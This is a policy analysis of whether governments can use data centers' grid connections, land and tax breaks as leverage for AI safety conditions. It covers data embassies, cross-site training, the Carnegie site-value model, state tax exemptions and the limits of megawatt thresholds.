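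The bill would also give some developers a new reason to stay off the grid permanently. A supplier would lose its exemption as soon as it connected to the grid, which would discourage a developer that had planned to run on its own generators for five years and then connect.

### Land under another country's law

Land cannot move, but a government can agree to apply foreign law to activity on it. Governments have started doing this with "data embassies," data centers that store a foreign country's data under that country's law.

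Estonia signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg in June 2017, ten years after cyberattacks showed how much the Estonian state depended on its computers. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper*, the Luxembourg site holds Estonia's land, population and business registers. Monaco later made a similar agreement.

The term "data embassy" suggests more independence than an embassy has. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors* explains that an embassy remains the host country's territory and subject to its law, but the host agrees not to search the building without consent. That concession is serious for AI oversight, because a host government's main advantage over other regulators is that it can send inspectors into the building.

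Saudi Arabia has proposed the most ambitious version. Its draft Global AI Hub Law describes three arrangements, which Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* sets out:

- In a private hub, a foreign government has a site to itself, with immunities for its staff, premises and data that it negotiates with Saudi Arabia.
- In an extended hub, a company operates under a foreign country's law, and that country's government guarantees that the company complies.
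- In a virtual hub, a company that hosts data for customers chooses which country's law and courts govern each customer's content. It can choose only a country where the customer lives or is incorporated.

The virtual hub looks most open to abuse. A developer could set up a subsidiary in a country with no AI rules, make that subsidiary the customer, and have the hub's operator choose that country's law. This resembles assigning a patent to an affiliate in a tax haven. The draft would still let Saudi authorities act if they reasonably thought the hosted content could harm the kingdom or another state.

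An extended hub could instead strengthen oversight. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, suggests that the European Union's AI Act could apply directly inside one. A European developer would then gain no legal advantage by training in Riyadh, and the Saudi government would have agreed in advance to let the Act apply there.

In every version, Saudi Arabia keeps control of the site. Its Council of Ministers could end any arrangement on national security or sovereignty grounds, and the hub's legal protections would then last for at least 120 days so that users could leave. That is ample time to copy out data and model weights, but little time to find another site for a large cluster.

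Saudi Arabia consulted on the draft in spring 2025, but it is not in force, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) also still describes it as a draft. Bahrain already has a law that lets foreign countries apply their own rules to designated cloud data centers, subject to approval case by case.

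In the United Arab Emirates, the company G42 is leading the effort and building the 5-gigawatt campus. In January 2026 it was trying to persuade foreign governments to keep their data in its buildings under those governments' own laws, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). Middle East AI News' *G42 introduces framework for cross-border sovereign AI* compares the plan to a flag that travels with the computing work. The same month, India and the Emirates agreed to explore digital embassies but still had to work out the rules, according to New Kerala's *India, UAE to Explore 'Digital Embassies' for Sovereign Data Security* (2026).

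So far these plans are mostly for storing governments' records, which is very different from hosting a frontier training run. But they show that a host country can trade away some of its jurisdiction. Gulf governments want data centers, and they can compete for them by giving up some control over what happens inside, much as countries compete by cutting taxes.

### Splitting a training run

Any rule that applies to large sites gives developers a reason to use several smaller ones. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on chips in several data centers, contrary to Thomas's claim that training requires all the chips to be in one place.

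To train a model, a developer repeats the same step many times. Each group of chips processes its own batch of data and calculates an adjustment to every weight. The groups then average their adjustments and apply the result. If the groups are at two sites, the sites have to exchange a full set of adjustments at every step.

The weights of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second is fast enough to send a finished model abroad, but far too slow for a transfer that has to happen every 10 seconds. A dedicated fiber link of 10 terabits per second can send the full set in 1.6 seconds. A company that can afford hundreds of thousands of chips can afford such a link between sites in the same region.

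Developers can also have the sites exchange data less often. If each site trains its own copy of the model for 1,000 steps, or nearly three hours, before the two average their copies, even the slow connection is fast enough, because each exchange takes less than half an hour. The copies diverge between averages, so the developer may need more computing to get an equally good model. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines spread over three continents, in a run that took less than a thousandth of the calculations of a frontier run.

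Many kinds of AI work are easier to split across sites than a single training run. Separate experiments don't need to exchange data. Developers also improve models by having them attempt millions of tasks and rewarding the successes. Copies of the model can make those attempts at any site that has the current weights.

An American reporting rule shows the weakness of counting computing power by site. Biden's order of October 2023 initially defined a large computing cluster as machines in a single data center that could together perform 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips. A company with 60,000 chips in each of two linked buildings in different cities would not have had to report a cluster. But the order also required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, however many buildings they used.

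A government can close the gap by counting all of a developer's sites together, but it needs information from the developer about who is using each site and for what. If some of the sites are abroad, no single host government can see the whole training run. Each could still shut down the part on its own land, which would slow the run but might not end it.

### At sea and in orbit

A developer could in principle run its computers at sea or in space, off every country's land, but early trials were tiny. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed container on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025.

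A frontier cluster in orbit would be very large. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, so supplying one gigawatt would take about 3 square kilometers of panels that convert a quarter of it to electricity. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so the cluster would also need more than a square kilometer of radiators.

Data centers at sea or in space would still be subject to national law. A country's sovereignty extends 12 nautical miles out to sea. Beyond that, a ship is mainly subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and shipowners often pick a flag for its light rules. The owner of a floating data center could do the same, but the data center would still need fuel, repairs and an internet link, which coastal governments could refuse to provide. In space, developers would have less choice of whose law applies. Under the Outer Space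 Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and rocket companies need a government's permission to launch.

### Where restrictions have sent data centers

Governments have restricted data centers for reasons unrelated to AI safety, and developers' responses give some idea of how much activity would move beyond the reach of an AI rule.

In Ohio and Texas, developers have stayed but changed their power source. The Ohio utility AEP stopped signing agreements with new data centers in March 2023. When it resumed in July 2025, it required them to pay for at least 85 percent of their requested capacity for 12 years. Ohio now has more on-site data center power under construction than any other state, and Thomas sees this partly as a response to AEP. Texas passed a law in June 2025 that lets its grid operator cut off very large users when power runs short, and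 Thomas suggests this may also have encouraged on-site generation. Both states have plenty of gas, so some developers would have built their own plants anyway.

Singapore's restrictions, by contrast, sent demand abroad. Johor was an unusually good substitute because it was close and had cheaper land. The worldwide AI boom came at the same time, so it is unclear how much of Johor's growth the restrictions caused. Singapore was also limiting how much companies could build, whereas a government that offered them land and power in return for safety tests would give them less reason to leave.

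Ireland has tried something closer to a condition on grid access. Data centers, most of them around Dublin, used 5 percent of the country's electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024 (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). The Irish energy regulator now requires new data centers to provide generation or storage to match the maximum power they request from the grid, and to add renewable supply. Operators must also consider whether the local network is already under strain. Developers in Ireland therefore provide on-site power to get a grid connection, which keeps the data center within the regulator's reach. The regulator expects data centers' share of demand to reach 31 percent by 2034. That forecast counts projects already under contract, so it does not show how many others the new conditions will deter.

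### When a rule brings data centers in

Strict rules can also attract data centers if companies have to build locally to comply. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) rates 158 countries' laws on sending personal data abroad, from 0 for no restriction to 6 where companies need official approval for every transfer. The United States scored 0, the European Union 4 and China 6. By the end of 2024, 71 countries had adopted a law that scored 4 or more.

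The study compared data center openings before and after each country adopted such a law, and also compared them with openings in countries that had not adopted one. Most countries saw no clear change. In economies where more of the industry sells directly to consumers, openings rose by about a third. Without the laws, these countries would have had roughly 22 percent fewer data centers.

Governments might have passed the laws just as they began trying to attract data centers, which could explain the rise. The study tested this with cryptocurrency mining sites, which benefit from the same kinds of subsidy but handle no personal data, and found no change in their numbers. Openings in the affected countries had also not been rising unusually fast before the laws passed. The results are still limited because the main data count sites regardless of size and cover large private operators better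 than small or public ones.

In the study's model, a burdensome law can increase local building. Suppose companies use 100 units of computing to serve a country and do 10 of them there. A new law makes them do 40 percent of the work locally, which costs more, so they cut their total use to 90 units. Local computing still rises from 10 units to 36. The effect should be strongest where local computing costs little more than computing abroad, and the study found a larger increase in countries with cheap electricity.

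These laws cover residents' data, which companies need in order to sell to those residents. A company that leaves the country loses its customers there as well as its site. That gives the government bargaining power that its land and electricity alone would not, at least if the market is worth having. This power would help most with data centers that serve users. Such a law gives a company no reason to train its models in the country unless the training uses data that the law covers.

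## How much a government can demand before a project goes elsewhere

A developer can usually avoid relying on one country's grid and land, but the alternative takes extra time or money. Premise 4, that a government can impose conditions without losing the project, holds as long as the conditions burden the developer less than going elsewhere would.

### Location-specific rent

Let V be what a data center is worth to its developer over its whole life: revenue minus costs, with later money counting for less than earlier money. The location-specific rent of a site is

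R = V(this site) − V(best alternative site)

A project stays only if the government's conditions cost the developer less than the rent, which is how much more the project is worth at that site than at the best alternative. Suppose a data center would be worth $10 billion in Ohio and $9.8 billion in Ontario, the best alternative. Ohio could impose conditions that cost up to $200 million. If the Ontario site were worth $10.1 billion, the rent would be negative, and Ohio would have to offer $100 million to match Ontario.

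C is the total cost of everything the authorities ask for. Noise limits, payments for new power lines and AI safety tests all come out of the same $200 million, so a county that bargains hard over noise leaves less of that money for a rule on model testing.

R is usually larger for a federal condition than for a state one, because the best alternative is then abroad.

### The Carnegie model

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) explains the financial model behind the Carnegie Endowment's country rankings. The model estimates V for a new 100 MW data center full of Nvidia GB200 chips in ten countries: the United States, Canada, India, South Korea, Australia, the United Arab Emirates, Finland, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. In the model, the owner is a large technology company that pays for the project out of its own profits.

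For each country, the model adds up construction, hardware, electricity, staff and taxes, and sets them against twelve years of revenue from renting out the chips. The owner replaces the chips every four years. Money loses about 6 percent of its value for each year the owner has to wait for it, after inflation. At the end, the model adds a sum for what the business would still be worth. An American site comes out at roughly $10 billion, and the study then changes one assumption at a time:

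| Change at the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opening six months late | $353 million |
| Losing typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because a full site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at first. Electricity is a small expense, at under 5 percent of revenue in the model's American case. Land is about 1 percent of the initial cost, and most of the rest is hardware, which costs much the same everywhere. Countries therefore differ mainly in how soon a developer can open a site.

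Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and trust the trends more than any single figure. Much of the relevant data is private. They have moderate-to-high confidence in their American timelines but less in the others, and their estimate for the Indian grid relies mostly on two projects. The model also counts money in whole years, so the cost of a delay rises unevenly, and a six-month delay costs more than half as much as a one-year delay.

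The rankings are most likely to change if the study is wrong to assume that computing sells for the same price in every country. In its check of cloud prices, most countries were within a 10 percent band, but South Korea's prices were 23 percent higher. A 5 percent rise in revenue raises the value of the site by about 8.5 percent, so small differences in price can outweigh large differences in cost.

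### What different conditions would cost

Suppose an American site could open a year before its best rival and the two were otherwise identical. Then R is $543 million.

A government might require outside auditors to work at the site, at the developer's expense. At $10 million a year for twelve years, they would cost about $84 million in today's money, or 15 percent of the rent. If officials also took three months to review the site's security before letting it open, the delay would cost another $178 million. The developer would still be $281 million better off than at the rival site. A year-long review alone would use up the whole rent.

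Limits on what the developer can do with the chips are more expensive. By the study's ratio, losing 1 percent of revenue costs about $170 million over the life of the site. A rule that kept 3 percent of the chips idle would cost about $510 million, almost the entire rent. Shutting down a full site for one month in its first year would lose nearly $200 million of revenue. Opening three months late would cost about the same, because a developer that opens late can usually put off paying for its chips.

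Inspections burden a project least when they cause no delay. The study estimates that an American project takes about 24 months from approval to running its first chips, which is enough time for officials to review security plans during construction.

Inspection also takes a smaller share of the rent as sites get bigger. Most data center costs grow in proportion to capacity, so a one-year lead at a one-gigawatt site would be worth about $5.4 billion. If auditors there cost twice as much as at the smaller site, they would take up about 3 percent of the rent. The sites that matter most for frontier training can therefore most easily afford this oversight.

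The model treats a data center as a business that rents out chips, but a company that develops its own AI models has more reason to hurry. Extra compute helps it build a better AI model sooner, which brings in customers and speeds up work on the next one. For such a company, the model underestimates both the value of a fast site and the harm from conditions that cause delay.

### A better site abroad

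In the model, the Emirates come out 3.5 percent ahead of the United States, mostly because projects there open two months sooner. That is about $350 million on a $10 billion data center. If every developer could choose freely between a typical American site and a typical Emirati one, the American rent would be negative, and the US government could not impose even the $84 million audit without losing projects.

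That lead is fragile. The price of computing would need to be only about 2 percent higher in the United States to erase it. The baseline also leaves out the war between the United States and Iran, during which Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates in March 2026 and damaged a third in Bahrain. The study considers two wartime scenarios:

| Scenario | Value in the Emirates compared with the United States | American rent against the Emirates |
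|---|---|---|
| No war | 3.5 percent higher | −$350 million |
| Short war: six-month delay, annual insurance at 0.5 percent of the initial cost | 1.7 percent lower | $170 million |
| Prolonged war: one-year delay, insurance at 1 percent | 7.8 percent lower | $780 million |

The last figure overstates American bargaining power, because in a prolonged war the Emirates would no longer be the best alternative. A one-year delay would drop the United States below Finland, Canada and India, so each of them must be less than $543 million behind it. The American rent in that scenario is therefore also less than $543 million, and perhaps much less.

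A rival location's capacity matters as well as its quality. The study cites a forecast that AI data centers will draw more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Running constantly, they would use about 880 terawatt-hours a year, more than the six Gulf states together generated in 2023 (just over 800). The Emirates can take some projects away from the United States but not most of them. Once the best Emirati sites are full, a developer has to compare Ohio with a worse alternative.

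The US government can also make foreign sites less attractive by withholding export licenses for advanced chips. This lets it demand more from projects at home, but the added leverage comes from its control over chips rather than from American land or electricity. A host country without that control, such as Canada, would have to rely on the advantages of its sites.

### When a grid queue gives a government power

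A long wait for a grid connection gives the officials who run the queue more bargaining power over a company that has to be in that country, such as one whose customers need their data nearby. It usually gives them less power over a developer that can go anywhere, because the wait lowers the value of every site they control.

Some developers are reportedly going to Belgium instead of Germany, where grid connections can take up to seven years. The study's estimate of time to power, which also allows for developers that generate their own electricity, is 42 months for Germany, the longest of the ten countries. The estimate is 40 months for South Korea, 34 for the United Kingdom and 22 for the Emirates. Germany also comes last in the rankings.

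A government has the most leverage when it can offer power soon and its rivals cannot. If American projects opened nine months sooner, the United States would overtake the Emirates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that governments create fast lanes for projects that meet certain criteria, such as using clean energy or paying for grid upgrades. They expect governments that can shorten approval times to have considerable freedom in what they ask for in return.

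Model testing could be one of the criteria for the fast lane. Saving a year would be worth $543 million to the developer of a 100 MW site, far more than the audit would cost. A developer that disliked the terms could stay in the ordinary queue, so the offer would not drive it away.

When a fast lane moves one project up the queue, a factory or housing development may have to wait longer. Officials who use the fast lane to win concessions also have less reason to shorten the ordinary queue.

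This leverage weakens as grid queues clear. Industry insiders report that two thirds of data center power requests disappear when developers have to pay to keep their place, so some of the queue is not real demand. The International Energy Agency calculated that the United States and the European Union could make room for about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if those centers cut their grid use 1 percent of the time.

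If these reforms let the rival site open three months after the American one instead of a year after, the rent would fall from $543 million to $178 million. The three-month security review alone would then use up all of it.

### After the developer has built

Once a developer has built, the amount a government can demand rises by the money the developer could not recover if it left. Epoch AI estimates that a 100 MW data center costs $4.4 billion. About $3 billion of that is computing hardware, which the owner could move, and the other $1.4 billion pays for the building, cooling and power equipment.

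Before construction, the developer would have to spend that $1.4 billion at either site, but once it has built, it would have to spend the money again only if it left. The rent therefore rises by up to $1.4 billion, from $543 million to about $1.9 billion. It rises by less if the developer can sell the old site for a good price, which is likely while buildings with power are scarce. But a buyer will pay less if the conditions apply to whoever occupies the site.

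A data center's owner can reconsider where to locate each time it replaces its chips. Data centers in Washington State paid no sales tax on their equipment, but under a new law, operators lose that exemption when they replace or refurbish old servers, according to E&E News' *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*. New data centers keep the exemption, so an owner may put its next generation of chips in a new building, in Washington or elsewhere, where they would be exempt.

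Investors plan for this hold-up problem. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, exempts their equipment from sales tax until 2035. The legislature's audit commission, JLARC, reported in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that companies typically compare sites by their cost over 15 to 20 years. Virginia would therefore have to extend the exemption well before 2035 to affect where they build. For the same reason, a rumor that a state will impose strict AI conditions in five years could lead companies to build elsewhere today.

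In 2026, the Virginia Senate's budget committee voted to end the state's data center tax exemption in January 2027, eight years early. The industry warned that this could halt investment, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. Khalil (2026) reported in *Virginia's business reputation at the center of state budget impasse* that much of the argument was about whether changing the terms would damage the state's reputation with business.

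A government can ease this worry by settling its conditions before construction and promising not to add to them. This is harder for AI safety than for noise, because nobody in 2026 can list the tests that a model will need in 2034. A government could instead promise limits, such as a maximum yearly cost and number of days offline, and decide on the tests later.

### Giving the rent away

At least 38 American states offer tax incentives to data centers, according to the Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026). When a state waives a tax that the developer would have paid anyway, it gives up part of the economic rent that it could have used to obtain regulatory conditions.

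Virginia's exemption lets data centers buy servers, cooling equipment and generators without paying sales tax. The state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission found that about 90 percent of the industry used it. In November 2026 the commission's staff estimated that it had saved companies an average of $811.5 million a year between fiscal years 2021 and 2025. The business it attracted paid $179.4 million a year in state taxes, or 22 cents for each dollar saved (Potomac Local News, *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1*, 2026).

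The 22 cents leave out local taxes. Loudoun County alone expects $1.3 billion from data centers this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). The state government bears much of the cost of the tax break, while the counties, which control the land, receive much of the revenue. A county that depends on that revenue is unlikely to risk it over AI safety.

Cardinal News (2026) also defends the exemption, pointing out that earlier JLARC studies ranked it second among Virginia's business incentives, with about $6 of labor income for each dollar of tax given up. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) argues that the exemption is not a subsidy, since states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax. That may be a good reason to keep it, but it doesn't affect the bargaining. Whether or not the exemption counts as a subsidy,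 the developer saves the same amount, and a state that ended it would use up the same amount of rent.

Georgia's figures are more useful for premise 4 because the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Data Center Tax Exemption* (2025) estimated that 70 percent of projects would have come without the tax break. Georgia gave up $474 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*, so about $330 million of that probably went to data centers that would have come anyway. The state's review still found that the exemption added more to the state's economy than it cost in revenue.

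If the 70 percent estimate is right, most developers would have built in Georgia without the tax exemption. The state could have attached safety conditions that cost developers as much as the exemption saved them, and kept that 70 percent while losing the other 30. But the estimate is shaky. A 2022 study for the state assumed that 90 percent of data center activity depended on the exemption, which would mean that almost any costly condition would drive developers away. Neither estimate is much help in predicting the effect of a nationwide condition, since a developer can avoid Georgia's taxes by moving to Tennessee but would have to leave the country to avoid a national rule.

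States have begun to recover some of the rent. In 2025, Minnesota ended its exemption for the electricity that data centers use, according to the Minnesota Legislative Budget Office (2026). The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia advocacy group, reports that Ohio's governor has paused that state's exemption and that Governor Greg Abbott has proposed ending Texas's. Each state that withdraws its exemption makes it safer for the next to do so, because the developer's best alternative is then worth less.

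Virginia's dispute ended in June 2026 with a compromise that kept the exemption and added a capped tax on the industry's electricity use, one of the fixed inputs (Aton 2026, *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*). It is the first statewide tax on data center power in the United States (Taylor 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). By October, state delegate Vivian Watts was telling colleagues, "We have leverage we never had before" (Kutner 2026, *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting on data center*). It is too early to know whether the tax has deterred any projects.

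Revenue from a tax on data center electricity can also make a government less willing to hold to its demands. Virginia is using this revenue to lower health insurance costs for 200,000 people, and Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates for 200,000*, warns that this could give the state a stake in more data centers being built. A legislature in that position would hesitate to approve a safety rule that might drive some of them away.

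A state can keep a tax break but attach conditions to it. Bloomberg Law's *Data Center Tax Breaks' Public Impact Depends on Their Design* (2026) describes Finland's tax relief for data centers that reuse their waste heat. Virginia's House of Delegates proposed keeping the exemption only for data centers that met clean energy targets ten years before the utility Dominion Energy has to. By July 2027, they would also have had to remove any on-site power plant that emits carbon dioxide. They could have kept back-up generators but would have needed cleaner ones by July 2031. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) said that this preserved the exemption "in name," which implies that few companies could meet the conditions.

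A state could attach AI safety conditions to its tax breaks in the same way. On the Carnegie figures, a typical set of state incentives is worth $338 million to a 100 MW site, enough to cover the $262 million cost of the auditors and the three-month review. A developer that found the conditions too expensive could give up the tax break and build without any testing. If the state attached the conditions to the building permit instead, the developer could not build there without accepting them, but it could still go to one of the many other states that offer the tax break with no AI conditions.

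## Whether electricity use tracks what AI oversight is for

Premise 5 is that conditions attached to a site's power and land cover the AI conduct that matters. A government writing such conditions has to decide which sites they apply to, and the obvious test is size in megawatts. That test works only if a site's electricity use is a good guide to what a developer can do there.

### From megawatts to a training run

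At the end of December 2025, two buildings were running at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that their computing hardware drew 206 MW and had about as much computing power as 100,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. That is about 2 kW per GPU, including its share of the servers and network.

NVIDIA advertises 720 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for a rack of 72 of these GPUs, using 8-bit numbers. The headline figure assumes that the chip can skip many of the calculations, which training rarely allows, so the usable speed is half that, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per GPU. The length of a training run is then

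days = operations ÷ (GPUs × speed per GPU × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation, the share of their top speed that chips achieve, is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 GPUs would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 6 days. Some training uses 16-bit numbers, for which SemiAnalysis lists half the speed. At that speed, the run would take about 12 days.

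By November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that all eight buildings were running, with 824 MW of hardware. They would complete the same run in 34 hours and pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three and a half hours.

A company would need 6,400 GPUs and 13 MW to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. At 20 MW, the size in the Sanders bill, training would take two months. A threshold of 100 MW would therefore miss many sites that could train such a model.

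A leading developer could not realistically work on 13 MW, because it uses many times as much compute for experiments as for the final training run. If the experiments took five times as much compute as that run, the whole project would last a year and a half at that power. A company that copied a published recipe could skip most of these experiments. High power use therefore identifies frontier developers better than it identifies those a year or two behind.

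### What happens to a fixed threshold

Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how much the computing power per megawatt can vary. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that each building has 79 MW of hardware, but newer buildings hold newer chips. The last column gives the time for 10²⁶ operations at 40 percent utilisation.

| Building | Opening | Computing power, in Nvidia H100s | Days for 10²⁶ operations |
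|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 37 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 30 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 13 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 5 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 4 |

AI hardware across the industry gets about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The computing that fits under a fixed megawatt limit therefore doubles about every two years.

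Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, and this matters more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the improvement at 2- to 6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with a range of 2 to 50, because it also counts better training data and the refinement of models after their main training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure, based on the smallest training runs that have matched each level of capability.

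The estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely publish how much compute they use. Many of the trend lines are based on only a few models, and the method occasionally gives absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year.

Suppose that training a dangerous model today takes 200 MW for three months. The table shows how soon a developer could train an equally dangerous model in three months with 20 MW, if chips also became 40 percent more efficient each year.

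| Yearly fall in the calculations needed | Yearly fall in the power needed | Time until 20 MW is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 19 months |
| 10-fold | 14-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 84-fold | 6 months |

The record for power capacity at one data center has doubled about every 10 months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold each year. A government that wants to oversee only the leading developers would therefore have to keep raising its power threshold, or it would soon be overseeing many mid-sized sites too. The threshold would have to keep falling if the goal were to stop anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous ability, so no single number would serve both goals for long.

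### Four hard cases

Consider a rule that requires model testing at any site above 20 MW.

The rule would often cover facilities by mistake, because an ordinary cloud center that stores photographs and runs websites might also draw 100 MW. Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW in 2023, many of them with no large AI cluster. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The Sanders bill's added test for dense racks or liquid cooling would exempt some of these facilities.

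A data center that only runs trained models for users is harder to classify. If the purpose is to control training, the rule should not cover it. If the government also worries about misuse, the rule should cover it, because the operator can watch for customers who are trying to build weapons. The operator could also switch the same chips to training overnight.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to prevent a site's chips from being used together for training. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones out of it. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the huge exchanges of data that training needs. Once inspectors had checked the wiring, a government could impose fewer requirements on the site.

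Any practical megawatt threshold would be too high to cover a small cluster that continues training an open model, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as the cluster does. Anyone can download an open model's published weights and train it further, and 64 GPUs could do this on about 130 kilowatts. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one proposed international agreement would ban such training above 10²³ operations. At the speeds used earlier, the 64 GPUs would pass that limit in 9 days.

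When a company trains a dangerous model in one country and someone runs it in another, the rule works in the first country, since training takes a large site and officials there can demand tests and good security. The rule may miss the model completely in the second country. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte. That fits in the memory of six GB200 GPUs, and eight would leave some working space and draw about 16 kilowatts. The second country's rule would catch a company that served the model to millions of people, but not a small group that wanted it for an attack.

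Running a model also keeps getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. A power rule is therefore most useful before a dangerous model is trained or its weights get out. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) makes the same point about compute limits generally.

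### Whether small developers catch up

A megawatt rule assumes that the most worrying abilities stay at large sites. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that they will spread to developers with little compute, because each extra calculation helps less than the one before. Their argument starts from an estimate of a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

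loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the number of calculations used in training. The loss cannot fall below 1.7 with any amount of compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. Ten times as much compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above 1.7.

Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, which buys 10²⁰ calculations. Each year, both benefit from cheaper chips (1.4-fold) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). The small developer keeps spending $1,000 per model, while the leader raises its spending about 3.6-fold every year.

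| Year | Leader's compute compared with the small developer's | Small developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 46 times | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 200 million times | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's spending keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may not keep frontier abilities from becoming common. They suggest that governments consider regulating data, algorithms and research breakthroughs instead. Grid and building permits give officials little control over any of these.

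The model assumes that all developers train on the same body of human text, that small developers get every algorithmic improvement immediately, and that loss is a good guide to ability. The evidence from real AI models is mixed. The best models at a given cost of use have been catching up with the best models overall. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow.

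The best reply concerns the second assumption. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested old and new designs at different scales and found that some of the most important improvements help more with more compute. Over a decade, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient at the frontier, but perhaps only 20 times more efficient for a run of 10¹⁶ calculations. If the small developer's algorithms improved only 20-fold in ten years, the gap in year 10 would be 0.30 instead of 0.09.

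That is an extreme case, because $1,000 buys ten thousand times as many calculations as those smallest runs used. The paper's experiments also stopped at about 10¹⁸ calculations, so its figures for the frontier are extrapolated far beyond its data.

Gundlach and colleagues concede that loss may be a poor guide to a model's ability. A tiny improvement in predicting text can reflect a new skill, such as learning the rules of arithmetic. Developers now also train models on synthetic data and by rewarding success at tasks, so the models are no longer just imitating human text. Where two sides compete, as in cyberattacks, a small advantage might decide who wins.

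For oversight, though, when small developers reach a dangerous level of capability matters more than whether they match the leader. At the rates in the model, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in five years. If algorithms improved 10-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, that drop would take about two and a half years. Gains that depend on scale would delay small developers further, but someone who stole a dangerous model's weights could have that capability immediately.

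Rules on large sites would therefore provide time, which Gundlach and colleagues call a "governance window," for trusted organisations to study powerful models before they become widespread. Barnett would use that time to prevent anyone from training dangerous models, and would add restrictions on research that makes training more efficient. Barnett also suggests that large sites could stay important if a model is dangerous only when run on a great deal of compute.

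### Using power as a trigger

Officials can use a site's power draw to decide who has to comply with a rule. This is convenient because utilities already meter electricity and grid operators know how much each large customer has requested.

Electricity use is a coarse way to identify AI training. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody has published the false-alarm rate of a test based on power alone, which might mistake climate simulation for AI training. Software identifies AI training more accurately when it also uses data on network traffic and chip activity. With that data, it was 95 percent accurate in cloud data centers whose operators cooperated.

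Software that detects large training runs would still produce mostly false alarms if those runs were rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 jobs are large training runs and the software is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job. It would flag 9 or 10 of the real ones and about 50 of the others, so about five out of six alarms would be false. A developer could also disguise its work, and nobody has systematically tested how well the software would detect disguised runs.

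A government can tolerate this mismatch if passing the power threshold triggers only a light duty, such as reporting which chips are in the building, who owns them and who uses them. The cloud center would file the report and have no further duties, while a company with thousands of AI chips would face questions about its models. The threshold for heavier duties could then depend on the amount of computation or on what a model can do, which officials can revise without changing anyone's grid connection.

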